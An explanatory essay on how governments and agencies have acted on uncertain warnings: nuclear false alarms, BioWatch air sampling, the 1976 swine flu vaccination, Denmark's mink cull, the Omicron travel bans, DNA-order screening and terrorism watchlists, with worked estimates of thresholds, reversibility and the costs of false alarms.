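His main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A warning of so few missiles was far more likely if the system had malfunctioned than if a first strike were under way. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the alarm to sunlight that high clouds over a Montana missile field reflected directly into the satellite's sensors. Ground radars could have checked the warning independently, but only once any warheads had risen above the horizon, which would have left Soviet leaders 15 minutes at most. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a very different angle with another satellite.

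On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice evidently never reached them. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

Accounts differ on how close the 1995 alarm came to causing disaster. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the weapons researcher Pavel Podvig rates the danger 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and says the Russian system would not launch in response to a single missile. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that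 the same alarm during a political crisis might have led Russia to launch. Both could be right, since a crisis would have raised the prior odds of an attack.

### What the nuclear warnings prove

In the American cases, a separate source of evidence revealed the error within minutes. The warning system compared data from satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine, with data from radars, which track the object itself, so a single fault was unlikely to cause false readings in both. Petrov's extra satellites were a weaker check because they belonged to the same system as the first. These cases are good evidence for checking a flag against a different kind of data before doing anything irreversible.

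The episodes do not show how likely a false alarm was to cause a war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was never close to war in June 1980, since people had correctly judged the data and could have stopped the process at many later steps. Five years later the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Four second-level conferences are too few to settle this disagreement, because even if each had a 50% chance of leading to a launch, all four would have ended safely about 6% of the time.

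None of the American alarms came during an acute crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have launched bombers or worse if tensions had been higher or a Soviet missile test had happened during one of the alarms.

Better sensors may not solve this. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2004) argues that the less reliable Soviet system was not necessarily much more dangerous than the American one. Soviet officers knew its gaps and questioned its alerts. American officers had good reason to trust their system, so they might be slower to doubt it on the rare occasions when it malfunctioned. Podvig opposed helping Russia repair its system, partly because repairs would make officers more confident in it. People could plausibly also be slower to doubt an accurate AI monitor, although a handful of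 incidents is too few to confirm this.

### How reversible is "reversible"?

Hart and Goldwater called the order to start the bombers' engines a prudent step. It resembled the hold in the earlier example because it protected the aircraft while officers checked the warning, and they could cancel it. But steps described as reversible often last longer and have more permanent effects than the description suggests. It is therefore worth measuring how long the correction takes, how complete it is, and who is harmed in the meantime.

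*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alert of 3 June minute by minute. NORAD reported that all was clear three minutes after the first false display, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. After that report, officers who already believed the data were wrong called a more senior conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call automatically triggered further precautions, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. On 6 June, when staff knew the equipment was producing errors, Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had agreed there was no attack. The officers' checklists covered how to respond to a warning but not what to do about a display they didn't trust.

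Time to correction should therefore include how long it takes someone to notice the mistake and get permission to fix it. A company that can restore an account in a minute may take a month to decide to do so. Suppose the hold in the earlier example causes a loss of 3 a day instead of 3 in total, and the flag still has a 1% chance of being right. After 15 days, the hold has caused as much loss as ignoring the flag would have, and the loss grows with each further day.

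Some effects remain even after a quick correction, and a step that one side can reverse may prompt an irreversible response from the other. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The fighters had landed, but the Soviet leadership now had a reason to worry about American computers. After the alerts of 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond with preparations of their own, and a defence official would not rule it out.

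The person harmed by a mistake often can't correct it. Petrov came under investigation after the 1983 alarm, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a system that the authorities had rushed into service. In ordinary monitoring, the flagged person usually bears the harm. Redress may clear a traveller's name but not replace a missed flight, a government can refund a wrongly collected debt years after the person needed the money, and nobody can bring back culled mink.

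If the company in the 15-day example bore only a tenth of the harm that the hold did to the user, it would have no reason of its own to hurry until 150 days had passed. A hold that expires unless a reviewer renews it would shift the burden of delay from the user to the company. That rule suits most flags, but it is risky for the few most serious ones, because a patient plotter could wait for the hold to expire.

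Small harms also add up. If the company suspended each of the million accounts its monitor flagged and restored each one after a day, harmless users would lose more than 2,700 years of access in total. If the company assumed that a day's suspension does no harm, it would leave this entire loss out of C.

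## What followed when disease and bioweapon warnings were acted on?

Health officials have often had to choose between a simple check and a drastic step before a test result was certain. Their longest record of false alarms comes from BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks. Officials responded to those alarms with phone calls and more tests. In other cases, governments vaccinated millions of people, killed millions of animals or closed borders on evidence that was also uncertain.

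### How BioWatch raises a flag

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes a network of about 600 collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas that draw air through filters. Workers take the filters to public health laboratories, usually once a day, and technicians test them for DNA from five kinds of dangerous microbe. They use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other stretches of the same microbe's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", the official name for a flag, 12 to 36 hours after the microbe reaches the filter. A local committee of health officials and emergency workers then decides how to respond.

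From 2003 to 2014 the laboratories declared 149 flags. None came from an attack or from any other threat to public health.

| 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 31 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

By the rule of three, the true precision could be as high as about 2%. The false positive rate was tiny, but biological attacks are even rarer than false positives. If 600 collectors had each supplied one filter a day throughout, the laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters and flagged one in 18,000.

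All the flags came from the tests for Brucella, which mainly affects cattle, and Francisella tularensis, which causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Most were tularemia flags, which experts attribute to harmless relatives of the bacterium that live in the environment and share some of its DNA. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common these relatives were. The Pentagon had set up a group to measure how often certain germs occur in nature, but according to the Los Angeles Times article *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012), officials disbanded it in the rush to deploy the collectors.

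DHS maintained that none of the flags was a false positive, because the system had detected a real organism each time. A National Academy of Sciences panel rejected this (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The panel's use of "false positive" is more helpful, because a city deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether anyone has released a weapon, and detecting a harmless soil bacterium doesn't show that.

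In 2011 and 2012 the programme adopted a stricter PCR cutoff and new tests, including some that could tell dangerous Francisella from its harmless relatives. The flags then stopped. GAO was cautious about crediting the changes, because the yearly counts had varied widely before without explanation. The stricter cutoff may also have reduced sensitivity somewhat. Microbes keep evolving, so new relatives will appear and the tests will need further adjustment.

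Nobody knows how many attacks BioWatch would miss. DHS cannot release live pathogens over a city to find out, so it relies on substitute agents, laboratory chambers and computer models. Its officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they had never combined the test results and the models to support that claim.

### What officials did with the flags

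By 2012, no state or local official had ordered an evacuation or distributed emergency medicines because of a BioWatch flag. The Los Angeles Times investigation describes what they did instead.

A prototype gave the first warning at Salt Lake City's airport during the 2002 Winter Olympics. A sample tested positive for anthrax, and four repeat tests were also positive. Governor Mike Leavitt kept hazardous-materials crews waiting nearby, without sirens or visible protective gear, and left the airport open. About three and a half hours later, a final round of tests came back negative, so the repeat tests on the same sample had evidently reproduced the first test's error.

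In August 2008, a sampler at the Democratic National Convention in Denver tested positive for tularemia on the day Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people. State officials noted that none of their own samplers had tested positive and that hospitals had seen no unusual infections. Because technicians in protective suits could have caused a panic, the officials had staff discreetly collect soil and water samples instead. The samples were clean, and the state closed the case six hours after the first call. Squirrels, which can carry tularemia, had been visiting a tree 12 yards from the sampler.

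These checks drew on different kinds of evidence and did little harm, but they took time, and speed was the reason for having BioWatch. In November 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was responsible for rushing medicines to the site of an attack, told White House aides that it would not send any until further sampling and analysis had confirmed a flag. That was a sensible action threshold given the record, but it meant that a flag could seldom bring treatment much sooner.

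Secrecy made some of the simple checks less effective. When three collectors in Houston indicated tularemia in October 2003, DHS told the city's health director not to tell doctors what she was looking for. Two years later, samplers around the National Mall in Washington indicated tularemia after tens of thousands of people had visited over a weekend. Fearing a panic, federal officials did not alert hospitals until CDC scientists began doing so on their own after six days. By then many visitors had gone home. Asking doctors to watch for a treatable disease is one of the mildest interventions available, and it should have come first here.

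Officials have gone further when they could tell who might have been exposed. After positive anthrax tests at two mailrooms in the Washington area, workers received preventive antibiotics. *Washington anthrax alarms appear false*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that more than 70 further samples showed no anthrax and that contamination in a contractor's laboratory may have caused the first result. The workers could stop taking the antibiotics.

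### Why BioWatch is still running

DHS has tried to replace BioWatch more than once. In April 2014 it cancelled a plan for boxes that would test the air automatically, after they had trouble in testing and DHS read a study as showing too little benefit for the cost. A later project would have used light-based sensors to detect biological material in the air immediately, and handheld equipment to confirm a warning (Los Angeles Times, 2019). GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off similar signals, which would mean more false alarms. DHS put that project on hold, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

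The office that ran BioWatch closed in 2026, and DHS divided its staff and duties among other agencies (Coyle, 2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*), but the collectors kept running. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* offered local agencies up to $10 million to operate them from May to July and described a network covering more than 30 metropolitan areas. The White House's 2027 budget request would continue to fund BioWatch, AFCEA reports. In September, DHS officials said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

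In CIDRAP's *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012), some local health officials said the programme was far from perfect but not ready to be scrapped. A rough calculation shows how they could be right. The DHS notice cites a CDC estimate that a biological attack would cost between $890 million and $48.8 billion, in 2023 money, for every 100,000 people exposed. BioWatch cost about $87 million in 2015. At that annual cost, it would break even if it averted the whole cost of one attack exposing 100,000 people every 10 years at the low estimate, or every 560 years at the high one. But it could avert only part of the cost, and nobody can say how much without a measure of its sensitivity.

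Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, suggests that the programme survived because it might one day detect an attack, and nobody wanted to be blamed for closing it.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new influenza virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen became severely ill, and one of them died. Blood tests suggested that about 230 had been infected. The virus disappeared from the base in February, and nobody found it spreading anywhere else.

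David Sencer, the director of the CDC, proposed vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. In his memo, he called widespread swine flu a strong possibility without giving a probability. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg reported that the expert advisers' estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2% to 20%. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March, and Congress voted $135 million for it.

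Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors then noticed that some recently vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies 400 or more extra cases. About one in twenty patients with the syndrome died. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, and the expected pandemic never occurred.

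Counting only deaths, even the lowest of the advisers' estimates could have justified vaccination. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans. If a new pandemic had been as deadly, and the vaccine had halved the risk for the fifth of the population who took it, the campaign would have prevented nearly 12,000 deaths and caused perhaps 25. By the usual formula, the threshold for vaccinating would be about a 0.2% chance of a pandemic. Officials could not have calculated this in March because they did not know about the Guillain-Barré risk, but even a fairly large unknown risk would have left the threshold below 2%.

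The better criticism is that officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared, a possibility raised by Russell Alexander, one of the advisers. Sencer's side answered that influenza could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That argument was serious in March but weaker by October, when the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg faulted officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision and for not settling in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

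### Denmark's mink

Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink fur when the coronavirus reached its farms in 2020. By early November, despite months of culling, the virus had spread to more than 200 farms, and people were catching mink-related strains. One strain, called Cluster 5, had infected 12 people in northern Jutland. In early laboratory tests, antibodies from people who had recovered from Covid-19 seemed less effective against this strain, which raised fears that vaccines would also be less effective.

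On 4 November the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers would have to kill every mink in the country, about 15 to 17 million animals. Within days it emerged that the government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected zones. The agriculture minister resigned. On 19 November the health ministry announced that Cluster 5 had probably died out, because nobody had detected it since September.

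By then most of the animals were dead, including the breeding stock farmers would have needed to start again. Parliament agreed to compensate farmers with up to about 19 billion kroner (roughly $3 billion). A commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, though it did not find that she had known the order was unlawful.

The government had two reasons for the cull, one stronger than the other. The evidence about Cluster 5 came from a dozen people and a few preliminary tests. The evidence that the virus was spreading between farms and into nearby towns was solid, and any large population of infected animals could have produced another variant. The cull may therefore have prevented harm, but nobody can now find out whether it did. Still, the weak evidence about Cluster 5 did not require the government to kill the healthy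 herds that week. It could have continued culling around infected farms while sequencing more human samples, which would have shown within days that Cluster 5 was no longer turning up.

### Omicron and the penalty for reporting

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a heavily mutated coronavirus variant to the World Health Organization (WHO), which named it Omicron two days later. Britain restricted travel from six southern African countries almost at once. The United States barred most travellers from eight, starting on 29 November. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

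South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishment for the country's advanced genetic sequencing. The bans hurt tourism at the start of the summer season. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights could leave them short of the chemicals they needed to keep sequencing the virus.

A government that knows little about a new variant can reasonably want a few extra weeks to vaccinate people and prepare hospitals. But a travel ban on the country that reports first gains little time if the variant has already spread abroad, and it discourages other countries from reporting. International surveillance depends on those reports and would miss more outbreaks without them. The harm of a false alarm includes this loss, which also occurs when the alarm is true. Testing travellers from every country would have avoided singling out the one that reported.

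### Watching for outbreaks in hospital records and the news

Syndromic surveillance looks for unusual numbers of people with similar symptoms, before any laboratory has identified a disease. It checks so many counts that false alarms are unavoidable. If a city tracks five groups of symptoms at 50 hospitals, and flags any count so high that it would occur by chance on only one day in 100, it will average two or three false flags a day.

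New York City's health department built one of the first large systems. Balter and colleagues (2005) reviewed the more than 200 flags it raised for stomach illness over nearly three years. Most of the citywide flags coincided with the yearly norovirus and rotavirus seasons. One caught a real rise in diarrhoea after the blackout of August 2003. But the system detected none of the dozens of local outbreaks that the department investigated over the same period, which doctors and the public had reported. Such data are more useful for following large epidemics than for finding small outbreaks.

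Software that learns from online data has had similar trouble. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza from people's searches, and Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that it had overestimated doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Other programs scan news and official notices in many languages. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, and the Canadian company BlueDot alerted its clients the next day. An epidemiologist at ProMED, a disease-reporting service run by human editors, was already working on a more detailed notice, which went out only about half an hour after HealthMap's. HealthMap had also rated the event only three out of five for seriousness, so a busy reader could easily have passed over it.

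### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests before shipping anything. Their software compares each order with known sequences and flags those that resemble a regulated pathogen or toxin. False alarms arise mainly because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, which also caused false alarms in BioWatch. A reviewer checks what a flagged sequence does and may ask the customer what it is for.

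Companies rarely publish how many legitimate orders they flag, but screening would cost little even at a fairly high rate. If a company flagged one order in 50 and each review cost $20, screening would add 40 cents to the average order. If only one flag in a million came from someone planning an attack, finding that person would cost $20 million, far less than even a small pandemic would cost. Most of the other flagged customers would lose a few hours or days.

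Missed threats are a bigger problem than false alarms in DNA-order screening. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins with unfamiliar sequences, and many of the redesigned versions got past the screening software. The developers then updated the software, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI companies use a related kind of screening for questions about biology.

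### What acting late has cost

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. *20 Years After the 2001 Anthrax Attacks* (Kellogg, 2021) reports that they also contaminated at least 17 postal facilities and did more than $1 billion in damage. When a Senate office opened one of the letters on 15 October, staff there promptly received antibiotics. Two workers from the Brentwood sorting centre, which had handled the same letter, died. Officials had kept the centre open for six days after the letter was opened because they believed a sealed envelope could not leak enough spores to harm anyone.

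Antibiotics would have been worth giving on very weak evidence of infection. *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026) recounts that five of the 11 people who developed inhaled anthrax in the 2001 attacks died. If a course of antibiotics killed one person in 100,000 and always prevented the disease, giving it to anyone with more than about a 1 in 45,000 chance of infection would save lives on balance. BioWatch, which the government created in response to attacks like these, would probably not have helped, since most of its collectors are outdoors.

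The slow response to early Covid-19 did far more harm. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a cluster of patients, and four days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed between people and closed off Wuhan three days later. Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. The official British inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down a week sooner would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total.

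These estimates come from models and concern a warning that turned out to be true. A government that locked down a city over every cluster of unexplained pneumonia would impose many unnecessary lockdowns. But officials in Wuhan could have taken smaller steps in the first days of January without much confidence that a pandemic was coming, such as testing more patients, telling hospitals to protect their staff and letting doctors talk.

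### Which responses suited a weak signal

Resampling the air, alerting hospitals, sequencing more samples and questioning a DNA customer imposed so little burden that they were justified even though the flags were nearly always false. The same was true of giving antibiotics to a small group with a plausible exposure. Producing a swine flu vaccine in 1976 was expensive, but it harmed nobody and let officials decide later whether to vaccinate people, so a 2% chance of a pandemic was enough to justify it.

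Governments should have had further evidence that the virus was spreading before injecting 40 million healthy people, better evidence than Cluster 5 supplied before killing every mink, and some reason to think that Omicron had not already escaped before banning travel. They could have delayed each measure by a few days or weeks to run a test that was already possible. They could not delay the 2020 lockdowns in the same way, because by mid-March British infections were doubling every few days and each week of further study meant thousands more deaths.

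## What have terrorism watchlists shown about acting on suspicion?

No laboratory test can show whether a person is planning an attack. A government may suspect someone based only on a tip or a record of whom that person has met, and it may have no better evidence years later. Since 2003 the United States has kept a central list of such people, now called the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, manages the list. People on it may face anything from a longer search at the airport to a ban on flying.

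### How a name gets onto the list

Intelligence agencies, law enforcement agencies and embassies nominate people for the terrorism watchlist. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) explains that nominations for international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of suspects, and that only the FBI makes nominations for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center then accepts or rejects each nomination.

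The usual standard for listing someone is a "reasonable suspicion" that the person has engaged in terrorism, prepared or aided it, or intends to. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a former director of the Center told Congress that a hunch is not enough, and neither is someone's religion or lawful speech by itself. No judge approves the listing, and the person has no chance to respond beforehand. The standard doesn't specify a probability, so nobody can tell whether it is above or below a sensible threshold for acting.

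The consequences depend on which part of the list the person is on. The table gives them for US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | What may happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and pose a threat of violent terrorism, for example against an aircraft | They cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
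| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and some further, secret criteria | Enhanced airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
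| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have links to someone who does | Citizens may lose faster airport screening, and permanent residents may face extra immigration checks |

This resembles the ladder of interventions in the water works case, except that harsher steps do not clearly require a higher probability. Officials still need only a reasonable suspicion to ban someone from flying, though it must be suspicion of something worse. That can be defensible, because preventing a bombing does more good than preventing a donation to a terrorist group. But a mistake also does more harm, since a person who cannot fly may be unable to keep a job or visit a dying parent.

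The exceptions also make it harder to say what counts as a false alarm. They can include relatives of suspects and people who endorse terrorism but have no known role in it. Such a person may be harmless and still be on the list correctly under its own rules.

### How many people are on it

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, put the US terrorist watchlist at about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons. That is hard to reconcile with CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023), which reported nearly twice as many about a year earlier.

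The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counted records rather than people. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reports that the list held about 1.8 million records in November 2022, and one person can have several, for example under different aliases. The gap was even wider at the end of 2008, when the list had more than 1.1 million identities but only about 400,000 people. If CBS counted records, its finding that the list had nearly doubled since 2017 is probably wrong too, because it gave the 2017 figure of 1.16 million as a count of individuals.

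The list may also have shrunk. CBS News reported that the FBI had begun requiring more identifying information for each entry and would remove people whose files contained too little information. No published figures show how many entries this removed.

### What complaints can and cannot show

Travellers who think the watchlist has caused them trouble can seek redress through a DHS programme. From December 2021 to September 2023, US persons sent it about 20,000 inquiries. GAO found that only 289 of those inquiries concerned the watchlist. Many of the other travellers had been picked at random for extra screening.

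Of the 289 inquiries, 171 (59%) led to no change. In another 88 (31%), the person was removed from the list, and in 9 (3%), the person was moved to a part of the list with milder consequences. The remaining 21 (7%) came from people whom screeners had mistaken for someone on the list.

The 31% figure can't be applied to the whole list, because people who noticed a problem and thought it worth reporting may have been innocent more often than the rest. Leaving out the 21 mistaken identities, 268 people on the list complained, which is under 5% of the US persons on it. The share of US persons wrongly listed could be anywhere from about 1.5% (the 88 removals), if everyone who did not complain belonged on the list, to nearly all of them, if none of those people did. The complaints also cover only US persons, who make up about half a percent of the people on the list.

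Removing someone from a watchlist or keeping them on it doesn't show whether the original listing was a mistake. Officials may remove someone who has since broken off contact with a suspect, even though the listing was reasonable when they made it. Keeping someone on the list means only that officials still have a reasonable suspicion, which an innocent person can arouse.

GAO found only 21 mistaken identities among 20,000 inquiries. This suggests that, at least for recent complaints by US persons, mistaken identity is much rarer than DHS has said. CBS cites a DHS statement that 98% of people who complained were "false positives" with names similar to those on the list. Mistaken matches were once far more common. In late 2006, a redress official said that screeners had wrongly matched about 30,000 airline passengers with names on federal watchlists over the previous year. The government later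 took over the matching from airlines and began to compare full names, dates of birth and sex. This raised the likelihood ratio of a match, because a stranger is much less likely to share all three than to share a name.

Most people on the watchlist cannot find out that they are on it. Since a federal judge found the old redress process unconstitutional in 2014, US persons who have been refused boarding can ask whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, why. Nine people asked during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive part of the watchlist and had not resolved the other eight cases.

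### What the FBI's own files showed

An audit of the FBI's case files gives better evidence than complaints do, because the auditors chose which cases to examine. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) found that 35% of the 68,669 identities examined, all of which had come from the FBI, were tied to cases with no current terrorism designation. Either the case's classification was out of date or the case had never concerned terrorism. The 35% figure is the report's best known, and it is easy to misread as the share of innocent people on the list.

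The auditors then checked a sample of these entries. The FBI had been right to list many of the people, but should have removed them when it closed their cases. One person stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed. So the figure mostly measures the FBI's failure to keep its records up to date. Some of the people had probably been harmless all along, but the audit did not try to count them.

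The auditors also sampled investigations from three field offices, in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis, and found errors in both directions.

| What the FBI should have done | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| List the subjects of terrorism investigations | In 15% of 216 cases, the FBI had failed to list at least one subject |
| List them promptly | 78% of 95 nominations were late, and these took 42 days on average |
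| Remove them when the case closes | In 8% of 85 closed cases, the FBI had wrongly left them on the list |
| Remove them promptly | In 72% of the closed cases removal was late, and took 60 days on average |

The FBI had no deadline for removals at the time, so the auditors counted a removal as late if it took longer than the ten working days allowed for nominations.

Delays in adding people to the watchlist and in removing them both had consequences. Nine people whose names matched those of suspects not yet listed tried to cross the US border at least ten times in all. Another nine people, whom the FBI should already have removed, came up in screening 13 times and were held up at least six of those times. An agency that takes weeks to act on its own decisions produces both false alarms and missed threats, and could reduce both by acting faster, without changing its threshold for listing people.

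The causes were ordinary. One agent had forgotten the paperwork, others did not know they had to list the subjects of domestic investigations, and some did not treat removals as a priority. More than 62,000 records had come from outside the normal process, and there was no regular procedure for removing them. Many included little or no explanation of why the person might be linked to terrorism.

The audit is old, and the FBI agreed to change many of these practices, but outdated entries have remained a problem. In 2023, officials told CBS that they did not have enough staff to review every file regularly, and a former official who helped create the list was sure that many people on it were dead.

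### Two slow corrections

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a watchlist nomination form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the lists she should *not* be on. He instead ticked the lists he thought she should be on, and the mistake put her on the No Fly List.

Two months later, police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport, where she was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. She flew out the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa. She asked for redress and received a letter that did not tell her whether she was on any list, and she sued in 2006.

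The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. The government had conceded that she posed no threat but had fought the case for years, partly by claiming that the evidence was too secret to disclose. In January 2014, just over nine years after the agent misread the form, a federal judge in *Ibrahim v. DHS* ordered the government to correct her records. The ruling did not restore her visa.

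Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents met him in Sudan, told him he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant. He refused. He did not return to the United States until 2015, on a private jet. By then he had sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list without explaining why it had put him there. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide.

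The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had declared that it would not put Fikre back on the list based on the information it then had. The justices held that this declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in the future. They did not decide whether he had ever belonged on the list, and his account of the meeting in Sudan remains an allegation.

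A watchlist listing can be harder to reverse than it seems. An official can remove a name in a few minutes, but for Ibrahim and Fikre it took years, because officials had little reason to hurry and neither of them could see the evidence they needed to challenge. Both had lawyers and were willing to pursue a long lawsuit. Someone who is only searched every time they fly would probably give up much sooner.

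### The bomber who was not on the list

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives sewn into his underwear. He tried to set them off as the plane approached Detroit. The explosives caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Five weeks earlier, his father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria to warn that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the son's name in its classified database, but officials judged that the tip did not meet the standard for the watchlist. Other agencies had intelligence that an al-Qaeda branch in Yemen was preparing an attack and working with a Nigerian, but nobody connected this to the father's warning. The son still had a valid US visa. Border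 officers had noticed the embassy's report and planned to question him when he landed.

Officials responded by revising the rules for nominations, and afterwards said that a credible tip from a single source could be enough. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reports that nominations rose as a result and that the list grew. The other main change was that border officers began checking passengers before they left for the United States.

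The second change dealt with the failure more directly by making an existing check happen earlier. That check had already picked out Abdulmutallab, but officers would have carried it out too late. The change took little effort and did not require officers to suspect anyone new. The new nomination rules lowered the threshold for everyone, although the government already had enough information to list him, according to the Senate committee's report. Looser rules would have caught him, but a search of the intelligence files after his father's visit would have caught him too.

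A father who reports his own son is also a much better source than most. He knows his son well and usually has strong reasons to keep quiet, so his warning is strong evidence. A stranger or a business rival may instead have something to gain from making a report. A rule that one tip is enough will therefore work well only if officials can tell these sources apart. They lowered the threshold anyway, probably because missing a bomber draws far more blame than wrongly listing a traveller.

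### Screening every passenger in Europe

The European Union also looks for suspects among people nobody has nominated to a watchlist. Airlines send booking records, including names, payment details and itineraries, to a police unit in each country. Software compares these records with police databases and with secret criteria meant to describe how criminals travel. A person must review every automated match before the unit passes it to the police, customs or border guards.

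*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that software with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 of some 500 million passengers a year. By Bayes' rule, most such flags will be false when real suspects are rare. The 99.9% is an assumption, since EU countries do not have to report their error rates.

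The few official figures suggest the software does worse. According to the European Commission, it flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and after review the units passed on only 0.11%. Reviewers therefore rejected the matches for nearly 0.5% of passengers, almost five times the assumed rate. The EU Court of Justice, which upheld the system with restrictions in 2022, noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be incorrect matches.

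A precision of up to one in six is still far higher than the one in 10,000 in the billion-account example. The system's base rate is much higher because it looks for many serious crimes besides terrorism, and for people the police already want. But a match counted as "correct" if a reviewer thought it worth passing on, and the court did not say how many of those people turned out to be criminals.

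Most passengers cleared by human review never learn about it, so it does them little harm. Wernick and colleagues object that the court treated this review as a remedy for discrimination and did not consider how many false alarms would arise even without bias. Reviewers can also make mistakes. A passenger they wrongly refer to the police may miss a flight during questioning, and cannot see the criteria that led to the stop. The court limited the number of people exposed to such mistakes by allowing countries to screen all flights within the EU only when they face a real terrorist threat. It also barred the software from changing its own criteria by machine learning.

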